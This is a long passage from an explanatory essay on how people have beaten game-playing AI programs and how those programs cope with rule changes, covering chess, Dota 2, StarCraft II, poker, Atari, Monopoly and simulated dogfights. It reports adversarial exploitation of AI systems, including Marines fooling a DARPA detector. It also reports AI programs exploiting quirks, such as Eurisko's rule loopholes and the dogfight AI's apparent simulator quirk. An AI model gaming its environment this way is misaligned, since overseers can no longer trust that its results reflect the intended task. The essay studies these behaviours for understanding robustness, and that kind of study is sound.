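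Kramnik drew the first game and won the next two by playing for slow advantages. ChessBase's *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) shows that the players exchanged queens on move 8 of the first game. Exchanging queens removes the most dangerous attacking pieces, and programs handled quick attacks best. However, it goes against some anti-computer advice, because a program can look further ahead when there are fewer pieces. Trailing 3–1 after four games, the Fritz team said it now knew to avoid queen exchanges as well as closed positions, according to ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* (2002).

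Fritz won the next two games, and the match ended 4–4. These wins are weak evidence that the team's change of plan worked, because Kramnik lost the fifth game through a bad blunder. In the sixth he sacrificed a piece for an attack, which is risky against a computer, and resigned in a position that Fritz probably could not have won. In the seventh he reached what ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) called a typical anti-computer position, but he could not take advantage of it and ended up defending for a draw. Months of practice against the same program helped Kramnik reach positions that it played badly, but he still had to outplay it for the rest of the game without a serious mistake.

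The last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov, a former world champion, beat Fritz in Bilbao. The programs still won that event 8–4 against three former champions. A year later Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz 4–2, as FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) records. He had again received a copy of the program in advance, and he steered the first five games towards anti-computer positions, drawing four and losing the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. He then lost the final game after choosing a more aggressive opening to try to level the match. Anti-computer play still helped him to draw, but he could no longer win with it.

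Faster computers are only part of the reason. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 a second and still won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, playing at grandmaster level. Programs had evidently become much better at choosing which lines to follow and judging the resulting positions. Later programs used neural networks, which can learn which slow advantages tend to win from the results of whole games.

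A slow plan succeeds only if the program stops searching too early and also misevaluates the position where it stops. Ordinary progress in chess programming reduced both errors, which gradually removed this weakness without anyone needing to target it. Go programs, however, kept misevaluating the ring-shaped groups even as they became stronger.

### The Dota 2 bot that the public could beat

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight each other, each player controlling a "hero" with special abilities. Each side has towers that defend the way to its base, and a steady stream of weak soldiers, called creeps, that no player controls. Some tournaments include a one-against-one version, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI trained a program for this version by having it play against itself, and brought it to The International, the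 game's world championship, in August 2017.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes that week in detail. On Monday the bot beat three strong players, but one of them, the professional Pajkatt, won one game out of three. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early, then lured the bot into a fight and used the wand and other items to heal. The bot was generally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. OpenAI added this choice of items to the training games and continued training.

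By Wednesday the bot could beat Arteezy, one of the game's top players, 10–0. On Thursday it beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, then played the previous day's version and won two of three games. On Friday the bot beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0 on the main stage. That day's announcement, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), described the bot as undefeated against many top professionals, including Sumail. This was true of the latest version, but the bot had changed almost daily, so a player who could beat one version had little chance to use the same idea again.

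OpenAI also let visitors to the event play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to win by any means. OpenAI did not say how many they won, but it sorted the successful methods into three types:

- A player could attract the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map. Without their support, the bot eventually lost its tower.
- A player could buy two cheap items that made the hero much faster than the bot at the start, get a quick first kill, and use the advantage to get the second.
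- A very skilled player could kill the bot almost immediately by landing three to five attacks in a short time.

The creep trick is the clearest irregular strategy because it wins without fighting the bot in the usual way. The early purchase is similar to Pajkatt's because it makes the bot's estimate of whether a fight is safe unreliable. The last method depends mostly on skill and shows only that a good player could sometimes win quickly.

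OpenAI thought it could fix all three much as it had fixed the problem with the wand. But it was already moving on to the full game. For that, it wrote, it would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never met.

### OpenAI Five and the public trial of 2019

OpenAI Five was the system for the full game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes several choices that made its training more varied. The program played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest, and the developers randomised the heroes and the heroes' item purchases. They also limited players to 17 of the 117 heroes and banned certain items that let one person control several units. These limits made the problem easier, but they also removed many of the strange situations that an opponent might have created.

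OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International in 2018. In April 2019, after eight times as much training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world at the time, though he did not think this mattered much.

Two games were too few to show whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2019) therefore let the public play against it for four days, saying it wanted to answer that question and learn how exploitable the program was. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and the program won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

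The win rate slightly overstates the program's strength, because people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some straight after the choice of heroes. Without these, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. This is still a remarkable record, but the average is a poor measure of exploitability, which depends on how the program does against the best opponent.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games, almost a quarter of the program's losses, and that three other teams won three in a row. These counts don't quite fit OpenAI's figures, because 29 winning teams with those records would need at least 44 wins between them. Players may have regrouped between games, or one of the counts may be wrong.

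ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the team with ten wins relied on split-pushing, in which players attack separate parts of the map and avoid meeting the whole enemy team. Human teams use it too, so it was not bizarre. Its success is consistent with Berner and colleagues' description of OpenAI Five, which relied heavily on large group battles and, in early versions, fell far behind when opponents refused to fight. If its training opponents were all copies that liked group battles, it would have had limited practice against a team that kept avoiding them.

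The repeat wins suggest that the team had found a real weakness, but nobody seems to have published how many games the team lost, so we don't know how reliable the method was. Four days of play against people was also a much weaker test than KataGo faced from its adversaries. OpenAI retired the program from competition after the trial, so probably no one will find out how well a trained adversary would have done against it.

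### AlphaStar and the search for its own weaknesses

Google DeepMind took a different approach with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy their opponents while seeing only part of the map. Armies and plans counter one another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that practises only against the latest version of itself may lose the ability to beat an older strategy.

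DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains how the developers tried to prevent this. They first trained a network to imitate human games and then created a league of programs that played one another. They regularly added new competitors by copying existing ones, and kept frozen copies of the old ones as opponents. The competitors had different goals, such as beating the whole league or beating one particular competitor.

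In a later version, published in Nature in October 2019, DeepMind called some of these opponents "exploiters". Exploiters work like the adversaries that researchers later trained against KataGo, but DeepMind included them in the original training, so they exposed the program's weaknesses while it was still learning.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. It had already beaten his teammate TLO by the same score, although TLO was not playing the alien race he specialised in. For these matches AlphaStar was a group of programs. DeepMind calculated the mixture of league members that was hardest for the rest of the league to exploit, and drew a different member from it for each game. A weakness MaNa noticed in one game might therefore be missing from the next opponent.

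MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new prototype. The earlier programs had received information about everything visible on the map at once, but this one had to move a camera as a person does. It had trained for seven days, compared with 14 for the original league. DeepMind reported that the camera version was nearly as strong as the others in internal tests, so the camera alone may not explain the loss. DeepMind did not describe how MaNa won. One game against a prototype is little evidence that he had found a lasting weakness, though his five earlier losses had given him experience of how AlphaStar played.

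The later version played anonymously on public servers in the summer of 2019 and ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The league had evidently produced a program that could handle a wide range of human opponents, but not necessarily all of them, because each exploiter finds only the weaknesses its own training leads it to.

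### Poker with almost nothing to exploit

Every two-player game like chess or Go has an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but it is usually very hard to find. Researchers have come extremely close to finding one for one form of poker.

The game is heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, where "limit" means that the rules fix the size of each bet and the number of raises. In 2015, Michael Bowling and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that their program, Cepheus, had essentially solved it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account.

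The game has about 319 trillion situations in which a player must act. The researchers reduced these to about 14 trillion by combining those that differ only in unimportant ways, such as which suit is which. For each one, Cepheus stores the probability of folding, calling or raising. It learned these probabilities by playing against itself and tracking "regret", which is how much better each action would have done than the program's actual choices.

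Suppose that in some situation the accumulated regret is 6 for raising, 2 for calling and −3 for folding. The program ignores the negative figure and divides its choices in proportion to the two positive ones, so next time it raises 75% of the time and calls 25%. The method used for Cepheus also resets the −3 to zero. If folding later turns out to be useful, the program can start using it immediately instead of first having to make up the 3 points. The researchers repeated this over the whole game 1,579 times, using 200 computers for more than two months.

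They could then calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent would win, which was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750 thousandths. If the big blind were $10 and they played 200 hands an hour, a perfect opponent would win just under $2 an hour on average.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because luck would hide such a small advantage for a lifetime. They imagine someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over the whole period, the average result per hand therefore has a standard deviation of

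5 ÷ √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

To be 95% confident that the strategy was not perfect, the player would need an average win of about 1.64 times this, or 1.05 thousandths of a big blind. Cepheus's exploitability is below that threshold. After 70 years, a perfect opponent would probably be ahead, but would still have a little more than a 1 in 20 chance of being behind.

Earlier poker programs show that match results are a poor measure of this kind of safety. The table gives their losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

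| Program | Loss to the best possible opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional poker players in 2008, but an opponent playing the best counter-strategy could have won 235 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. Professionals commonly aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand against a weaker player. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, but was nearly twice as exploitable. A near-equilibrium program like Cepheus doesn't adjust its play to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so a program with large weaknesses can still lose to it only slowly.

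The researchers also put Cepheus on a website where anyone could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over two years, visitors under 39,564 usernames played more than 3.5 million hands. Many gave up quickly, so the researchers looked separately at those who had played at least 500. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, they ranked these players on half of their hands and measured the results on the other half. Cepheus beat even the top fifth by 0.087 big blinds per hand. Visitors could study its fixed strategy for as long as they liked, but it had almost no weaknesses to exploit.

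### Why the guarantee stops at two players and one set of rules

Cepheus's stored probabilities apply only to the decisions that arise in limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, most situations are missing from its strategy. A smaller rule change might only alter what each result is worth. Cepheus could still play, but someone would have to recalculate its exploitability, since a change of this kind was enough to make the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors exploitable. The same is true if a tournament rewards something other than winning the most chips on average.

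The restriction to two players is less obvious. With three or more, an equilibrium means only that no single player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It does not protect a player if two opponents change together.

A simple three-player game shows the difference. Each player chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gives each of them a point. If all three match, no points change hands. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose at random with equal probability, because each player then breaks even on average and none can do better by changing alone. But if two players always choose heads while the third keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the third will be the odd one out half the time and lose an average of one point per round.

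Poker players at a full table could cooperate in a similar way, even by accident. A program can still be very strong against several opponents, but it cannot get the same guarantee just by finding an equilibrium.

Researchers cannot currently calculate the exact exploitability of a leading program for Go or Dota 2 because the games are far too large. If an adversary beats such a program, the program's exploitability is at least as high as the adversary's winnings. A better adversary may still exist even if every known one loses.

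### Marines in a cardboard box

A similar problem can arise outside games. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a story from defence analyst Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the developers challenged them to touch the robot undetected.

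All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said the pair under the box giggled the whole way.

The system had learned to recognise people walking, apparently without examples of people trying to avoid detection. This made it a much easier target than KataGo or OpenAI Five, which had trained against opponents trying to win. The story is an anecdote about an experimental system, with no test data to show how often each trick would have worked, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the story did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023. Still, it illustrates that an irregular strategy may take little effort when a system has trained only on cooperative behaviour.

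### The conditions for success

An irregular strategy needs, above all, a gap in the program's training or in how it judges positions that an opponent can reach through legal play. The gap must also be large enough to decide the game. Pajkatt could make the bot misjudge a fight that mattered. Against Cepheus, the largest possible gain is too small for even a perfect opponent to notice in a reasonable time.

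The challenger then needs enough access to the same opponent to find the gap and practise using it. Kramnik had that access in 2002 and Kasparov did not in 1997, which may help explain why similar methods worked better for Kramnik. The amount of access needed varies widely. The Marines needed about a day, while the adversary that beat KataGo needed around a million games. But once someone has found a method, others may be able to copy it after studying a few examples.

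The method must also keep working long enough to be useful. OpenAI changed its one-against-one bot within days, so Pajkatt's win did not give later professionals an easy way to beat it. The visitors who found other tricks were helped by the fact that the developers were no longer concentrating on that version of the game. A repair may be narrow, as it was in Go, where small changes to a known attack could make it work again. But a challenger has to find those changes, and may not get another long series of games to look for them.

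Developers can make a weakness harder to exploit by switching programs between games, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. This helps only if the programs have different weaknesses. Several Go programs from different teams misjudged the same kind of ring of stones, so switching among them would have given limited protection.

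## Changing the rules while the machine stays the same

An irregular strategy works only if a program has a weak point and someone finds it. Changing the rules looks easier, because the challenger can create the weak point. If the program stays the same, the effect of a rule change ranges from no damage to play that is worse than random.

### Kinds of rule change

A rule change can alter the starting position, the legal moves, their effects, the goal, or the layout (the set of possible positions). If a frozen program uses search, someone has to give it the new rules as code, but it still counts as frozen as long as its weights and formulas stay the same.

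*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) uses chess to illustrate a classification of changes from SAIL-ON, a DARPA programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 and developed systems to cope with unannounced changes. Adding columns to the board changes the layout, and swapping the rooks with the bishops changes the starting position. If a player who captures a piece also loses one, the effect of a move has changed. Requiring a player to capture one piece of each type to win changes the goal, and banning the pawn's two-square first move changes the legal moves. The classification also includes an opponent who tries a new opening or takes longer over each move, but these leave the rules of chess unchanged.

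A new goal is often a deeper change than a new starting position, but a very small game shows that the kind of change is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

### A matchstick game

Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The perfect strategy is to leave a multiple of four. If the opponent then takes *k* matches, the player takes 4 − *k*, which leaves a multiple of four again and eventually none. If the pile is already a multiple of four on the player's turn, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the player takes one match in case the opponent makes a mistake.

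If the goal is reversed, so that whoever takes the last match loses, this player can lose by keeping its old strategy. From ten matches, it takes two and leaves eight. The opponent takes three and leaves five. The player then takes one and leaves four, the opponent takes three and leaves one, and the player has to take the last match.

In the reversed game, the right piles to leave are one, five, nine and so on, so the player should have started by taking one match. Because the frozen player was perfect at the opposite game, it misses the winning move whenever there is one. It therefore does worse than a player choosing at random, who would find the winning move at least a third of the time.

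A program that searches avoids this problem because only one value has to change. Let W(*n*) mean that the player whose turn it is can win with *n* matches left. In both games, W(*n*) is true if the player can move to a pile for which W is false. When no matches are left, the opponent has just taken the last one, which wins the ordinary game and loses the reversed one, so W(0) is false in the ordinary game and true in the reversed game. With that value changed, the same program works upwards from zero, calculates that the losing piles are now one, five and nine, and plays perfectly from its first move.

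The table shows what other changes do to the frozen player.

| What changes | New rule | Result for the frozen player |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | There are two piles | Its recipe gives no move |
| Starting position | The pile starts with 11 matches | It still plays perfectly |
| Legal moves | Players may take up to four | It loses games it could win |
| Effects of moves | After a player takes two, one goes back | It still plays perfectly |
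| Goal | Taking the last match loses | It misses every winning move |

With 11 matches and a limit of four, the right first move is to take one and leave ten. The frozen player takes three and leaves eight. Its opponent then takes three. The frozen player takes one, and the opponent takes the last four in one move, which the old rules did not allow.

The new effect happens to be harmless to the frozen player. Taking two matches now shrinks the pile by only one, so every turn removes one or three, and a player wins by leaving an even number. The frozen player's multiples of four are all even, so a challenger who chose this change would gain nothing, even though it alters the game considerably.

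### Where a program keeps the rules

The searching program behaves like AlphaZero's search, which follows new rules at once. The frozen player behaves like AlphaZero's network, which still favours positions that were good in the old game.

How well the combination plays depends on how far ahead it can search. If the program is given the reversed goal but keeps a network trained on the ordinary matchstick game, it can still find the right move with three matches left, because it can search to the end. With 300 left, the search stops long before the end, and the network evaluates the positions there as if the old goal still applied. Go and chess games are also too long to search to the end, so a frozen AlphaZero with a reversed goal would presumably play terribly for most of the game and sensibly in the last few moves. After a minor change, the network's old evaluations might still be mostly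 right.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between people and machines, reports one critic's complaint that AlphaGo and its successors cannot handle variations of the game without further training, and do not learn the rules or the method of search for themselves, as people can. General game-playing programs avoid the first problem. As Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, they keep the same reasoning machinery when the formal description of the game changes. However, they typically start each new game without the trained judgement that makes AlphaZero so strong.

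Whether a rule is new to a machine also depends on its training. KataGo trained under many sets of Go rules, so an opponent is unlikely to gain much by switching between them.

### Atari games in other modes

Programs that learn Atari video games from the screen are a good test of absorbed skill, because many play without search or a copy of the rules. One of the best known is DQN, which DeepMind introduced in the 2010s. Its network takes recent images from the game and estimates the future score for each joystick action.

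In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used the alternative modes that Atari's designers built into the original games. They trained DQN on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes without further training. They also trained new copies from scratch on each of those other modes to see what score DQN could reach there. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

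| Game and change | Default mode | Changed mode, frozen | Changed mode, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout: bricks mostly invisible | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders: shields move | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and "go up and avoid the cars" works in every mode. DQN evidently learned something narrower, because when some cars began to vary their speed, the frozen network scored about half as much as a copy newly trained on that mode. The new copy's score shows that the mode was barely harder than the original, so most of the loss came from the frozen network's failure to adapt to the change.

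The result on the busier version of Freeway is less clear, since even a newly trained copy scored only 4.8. Farebrother and colleagues tested the original network regularly during its training. Its scores on the busier roads first rose and then fell while it kept improving on the default road, so it was losing general skill as it specialised. Two standard techniques that discourage a network from relying on narrow details raised the score on the road with varying speeds from 15.8 to 20.6, and on the busier road from 0.2 to 5.8. They helped much less in some other games.

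### Making the game easier

A lower score after a rule change may only mean that the new game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) by making games easier. Atari's source code is not public, so they altered the values in the console's memory while a game was running. In one variation of Freeway, all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, where a mother has to reach her joey, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts that can kill her.

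Their change to Pong shows why a trained program can fail at an easier game. The computer-controlled paddle normally follows the ball, so its height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that trained programs rely on this clue. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opposing paddle stops moving after it returns the ball. A person would hardly notice the change, or would welcome it, but the program can no longer use the paddle to locate the ball.

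The researchers tested several kinds of program on 17 games, each with between one and four variations. Every kind did much worse on the variations overall. In a closer comparison on 15 games, the best of the standard programs, IMPALA, lost more than half its score in ten. Programs that work from a list of objects and their positions, instead of raw images, coped well with changes of colour. Their scores still fell a lot when the game's behaviour changed, although a version that used decision trees lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

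About 130 people also played, each on one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player but made each robbery worth more. They fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or had memorised safe routes that no longer worked. The programs' scores fell even more than people's did on the new maze.

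This is strong evidence that a frozen program can fail at an easier version of a game it has mastered. The comparison with people is less fair, because only the people could keep learning during the variation. They also always played the variation last, after up to half an hour of practice, which may account for some of their improvement. And they were beginners, who had little specialised skill to lose.

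A large drop doesn't necessarily mean that a person could now beat the program, either. IMPALA's average on the variations was still above the expert human level. But that level came from experts playing the original games, so an expert might do considerably better on the easier variations.

### Monopoly with unannounced changes

The Atari researchers chose both the changes and the programs to test. In SAIL-ON, some teams built programs and others devised the changes, and the builders did not know in advance what would change. A program could not stop to retrain when a change arrived.

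One of the test games was Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the simulator, GNOME, which can alter the board, dice, prices and much else. Some changes look trivial but have large effects. In the American version, Boardwalk and Park Place are the two dark blue properties, and a player must own both before building on either. Turning both lime green, a colour no other property has, changes nothing important, but if only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build there immediately.

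Adding a third die also makes a player less likely to land on several neighbouring properties in a row, so owning a set becomes less profitable. For example, Boardwalk is two squares beyond Park Place, so a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing there next with two dice but no chance with three, because the lowest possible total is three. Kejriwal, writing in The Conversation, gives a simpler example of a rule change, in which players pay a wealth tax when they pass Go instead of collecting $200. A program that spends nearly all its cash on property may then run out of money.

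In a typical test, the program plays a long series of games. The evaluators introduce a change partway through, leave it in place, and compare how often the program wins before and after. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report results for their program, which did best on most measures in an independent evaluation. It played 100 games per trial against three fixed opponents and won 76% of its games before any change. The table shows how often it won afterwards.

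| Type of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object or action | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| New values, such as rents | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| Rearranged properties or colour groups | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The hard changes in the first row removed almost all of the program's advantage, since four equally good players would each win 25% of the time. Another team's program won 43% of its games under those changes. In most other conditions, the first program's win rate fell only a little, and in some it rose. The fixed opponents also had to play under the new rules, and the changes may have hurt them more.

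The program kept most of its strength because of its design. It looks one move ahead and scores the result with a formula that includes its assets, the rents it expects to collect and pay, and the value of completing a colour group. The developers chose this approach over a large pre-trained network because they could not know which rule changes to train it for. The formula takes rents, colours and dice probabilities from the current game. It halves a colour group's potential value for each property the player is missing, so a player who owns Boardwalk but not Park Place gets half the potential value of the dark blue group. If Boardwalk becomes a group of its own, no property is missing, so the same formula no longer halves the value.

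This program isn't strictly frozen, since it updates its estimates as it plays. It can work out from the rolls that a die is biased, for example. But its basic formula stays the same. The formula can handle a new rent, because that only changes a number. It fails when a rule change adds something it can't represent, which may include a new kind of action.

The program correctly detected only 32% of the hard rearrangements but won 82% of its games under them. Holder and colleagues report the same pattern across SAIL-ON. Performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it, and some programs that never adapted still performed well because their method did not rely on the detail that had changed.

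### When fixed strategies meet new payoffs

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, studied strategies that could not adapt to the new rules. They began with 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In their standard version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Every pair of strategies played 100 rounds, and the researchers then repeated the tournament with 20 different sets of payoffs.

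Multiplying every payoff by 100 changed no results. Another set of payoffs always gave both players the same number of points, so every match was a tie. When the best outcome went to a player who cooperated while the other defected, cooperative strategies rose in the standings and the others fell. Across all 20 changes, the average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies differed significantly from their usual values, at the 99% confidence level. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but some may be small. "Tit for tat", which copies the opponent's previous choice, stayed fairly steady, while always cooperating and always defecting varied most.

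Each match divided a fixed total between the two players, so one strategy's loss was always the other's gain. A rule change therefore helps a challenger beat the machine only if it weakens the machine more than it weakens the challenger.

The researchers also tried five rule changes on ten simple poker strategies. Making players exchange hands before showing them shifted the average division of the money by about nine percentage points. Forcing players either to bet everything or to fold after the first shared cards shifted it by about seven. Shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the values of the cards, and using only tens and above had smaller effects. But these strategies were weak. Even under the original rules, one of the more elaborate ones ended up with only 24% of the money against a player who acted at random. Changing the cards' values does little harm to a strategy that barely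 uses its cards, so these results are probably a poor guide to how an expert program like Cepheus would do.

### People under new rules

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), an influential paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues, argues that people adapt to changes in Go more easily than AlphaGo because of how they understand the game. Go players can adapt to boards from 9-by-9 to 38-by-38, and to boards shaped like triangles, hexagons or a map of the English city of Milton Keynes. People would have to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo for many of these boards. A person knows that Go has an opponent, a goal, and rules for placing stones and scoring, and can reason from these when the board changes.

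Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people use general knowledge from earlier games to build a model of the new one from a little experience. Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the AI programs in one SAIL-ON test, which used a copy of the video game Angry Birds with altered physics.

The Go argument shows that people can start playing a variant straight away, but not how well they play it. A professional on a triangular board can't use standard corner sequences or much of the experience they rely on to recognise good shapes. A program that searches with the right board and rules might still win even if its network is poorly suited to the variant, provided the network can process the new board at all.

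Experiments suggest that human experts also lose some of their advantage when the rules change. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes a 1989 study by Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg in which bridge players faced a computer under altered rules. The experts still outperformed the novices, but deep changes to the game's structure troubled them more than the novices, while changes to its appearance hurt the novices more. *Expertise as mental set*, a study of creative problem solving, identifies one of the deep changes as a new bidding procedure. It also describes a study in which experienced accountants were less likely than novices to apply a new tax rule correctly just after reading it.

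Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, so bridge experts are not experts at it. This is a fair point about what expertise means, but it applies equally to machines. An unchanged chess program that struggles with a variant is still an expert at chess, just as a bridge champion who struggles with new bidding rules is still an expert at bridge.

One study measured a different kind of inflexibility in strong chess players, using the ordinary rules. The players worked on positions that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. Seeing the familiar solution reduced their performance on these problems to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least affected.

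An earlier chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma shows how specific this effect can be. When a familiar solution was available, players chose the best one only 11% of the time. For another group, Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of the players found the best one. A rule change could likewise help a human expert by making an old habit obviously useless. It wouldn't help the matchstick player in this way, because nothing in its recipe responds to losing.

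Human experts also do worse when the rules change, but the bridge experts kept some of their lead, whereas several frozen Atari programs lost most of their score. Whether a human expert can beat a frozen champion under new rules therefore depends on how much worse each one does and how far ahead the machine started.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020, DARPA held a contest in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems finished ahead of seven other companies' programs and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. According to DIGIT, the programs were not allowed to learn during the trials, so the pilot faced a program that stayed the same.

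The contest's rules suited the program's tactics. The program would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, according to the Center for Public Integrity, American pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The simulation let the program ignore the risk of colliding with an enemy, or of flying through the debris after destroying one at very close range.

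It also gave the program perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, told The Next Web (2020) that the AI might have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator that nobody had considered.

Banning the head-on attack would have been a simple change to the legal moves, but it might not have saved the pilot, call sign Banger. He had watched the earlier rounds and tried to avoid the attack with evasive manoeuvres, which kept him alive longer. At one point the program could not get its gun low enough to shoot, but it was soon behind him again. He never fired a shot in five fights. However, the program had prepared for a contest that allowed head-on attacks, and nobody reported a rematch without them.

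DARPA's programme then moved to real aircraft. In 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. The Air Force did not announce who won. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so these fights tested a system that its developers were still adapting.

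## Relearning after the rules change

Developers can adapt most game-playing programs, such as the one that flew the X-62A, to new conditions. A challenger who gains from a rule change therefore has to win before the developers catch up, which has taken anywhere from a few hours to more than a decade.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

An early test came from *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game that is part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits, and the fleets then fight. Designing a ship means choosing about 50 values, such as armour thickness and engine size, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had never played the game when he entered the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, with a fleet he had designed with the help of his program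 Eurisko. He won, and he won again in 1982 under different rules.

Lenat described the method in *EURISKO* (1983). He gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start with. It changed the design at random, threw out anything illegal, and simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one. It then compared the two fleets and proposed rules of thumb that would explain the result, such as "more armour is better". Rules that also fitted earlier battles guided the next changes. The tournament's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet, and most entrants brought something similar.

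Lenat brought 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small missiles. In a typical battle, he lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and his opponent lost five. After four exchanges he had 46 left and his opponent had one.

Some of the designs took advantage of quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The program also found that a tiny, agile ship was almost impossible to hit. One such ship could keep fighting while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, which the rules allowed. In the final, Lenat explained this to an opponent who also had heavily armoured ships, and the opponent surrendered without fighting.

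For 1982 the organisers banned repairs, among other changes. Lenat wrote that many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or useless, but that most of its general rules of thumb still held. One was to choose nearly extreme values, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. Using this rule, the program quickly designed a ship with practically no defences, which had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour.

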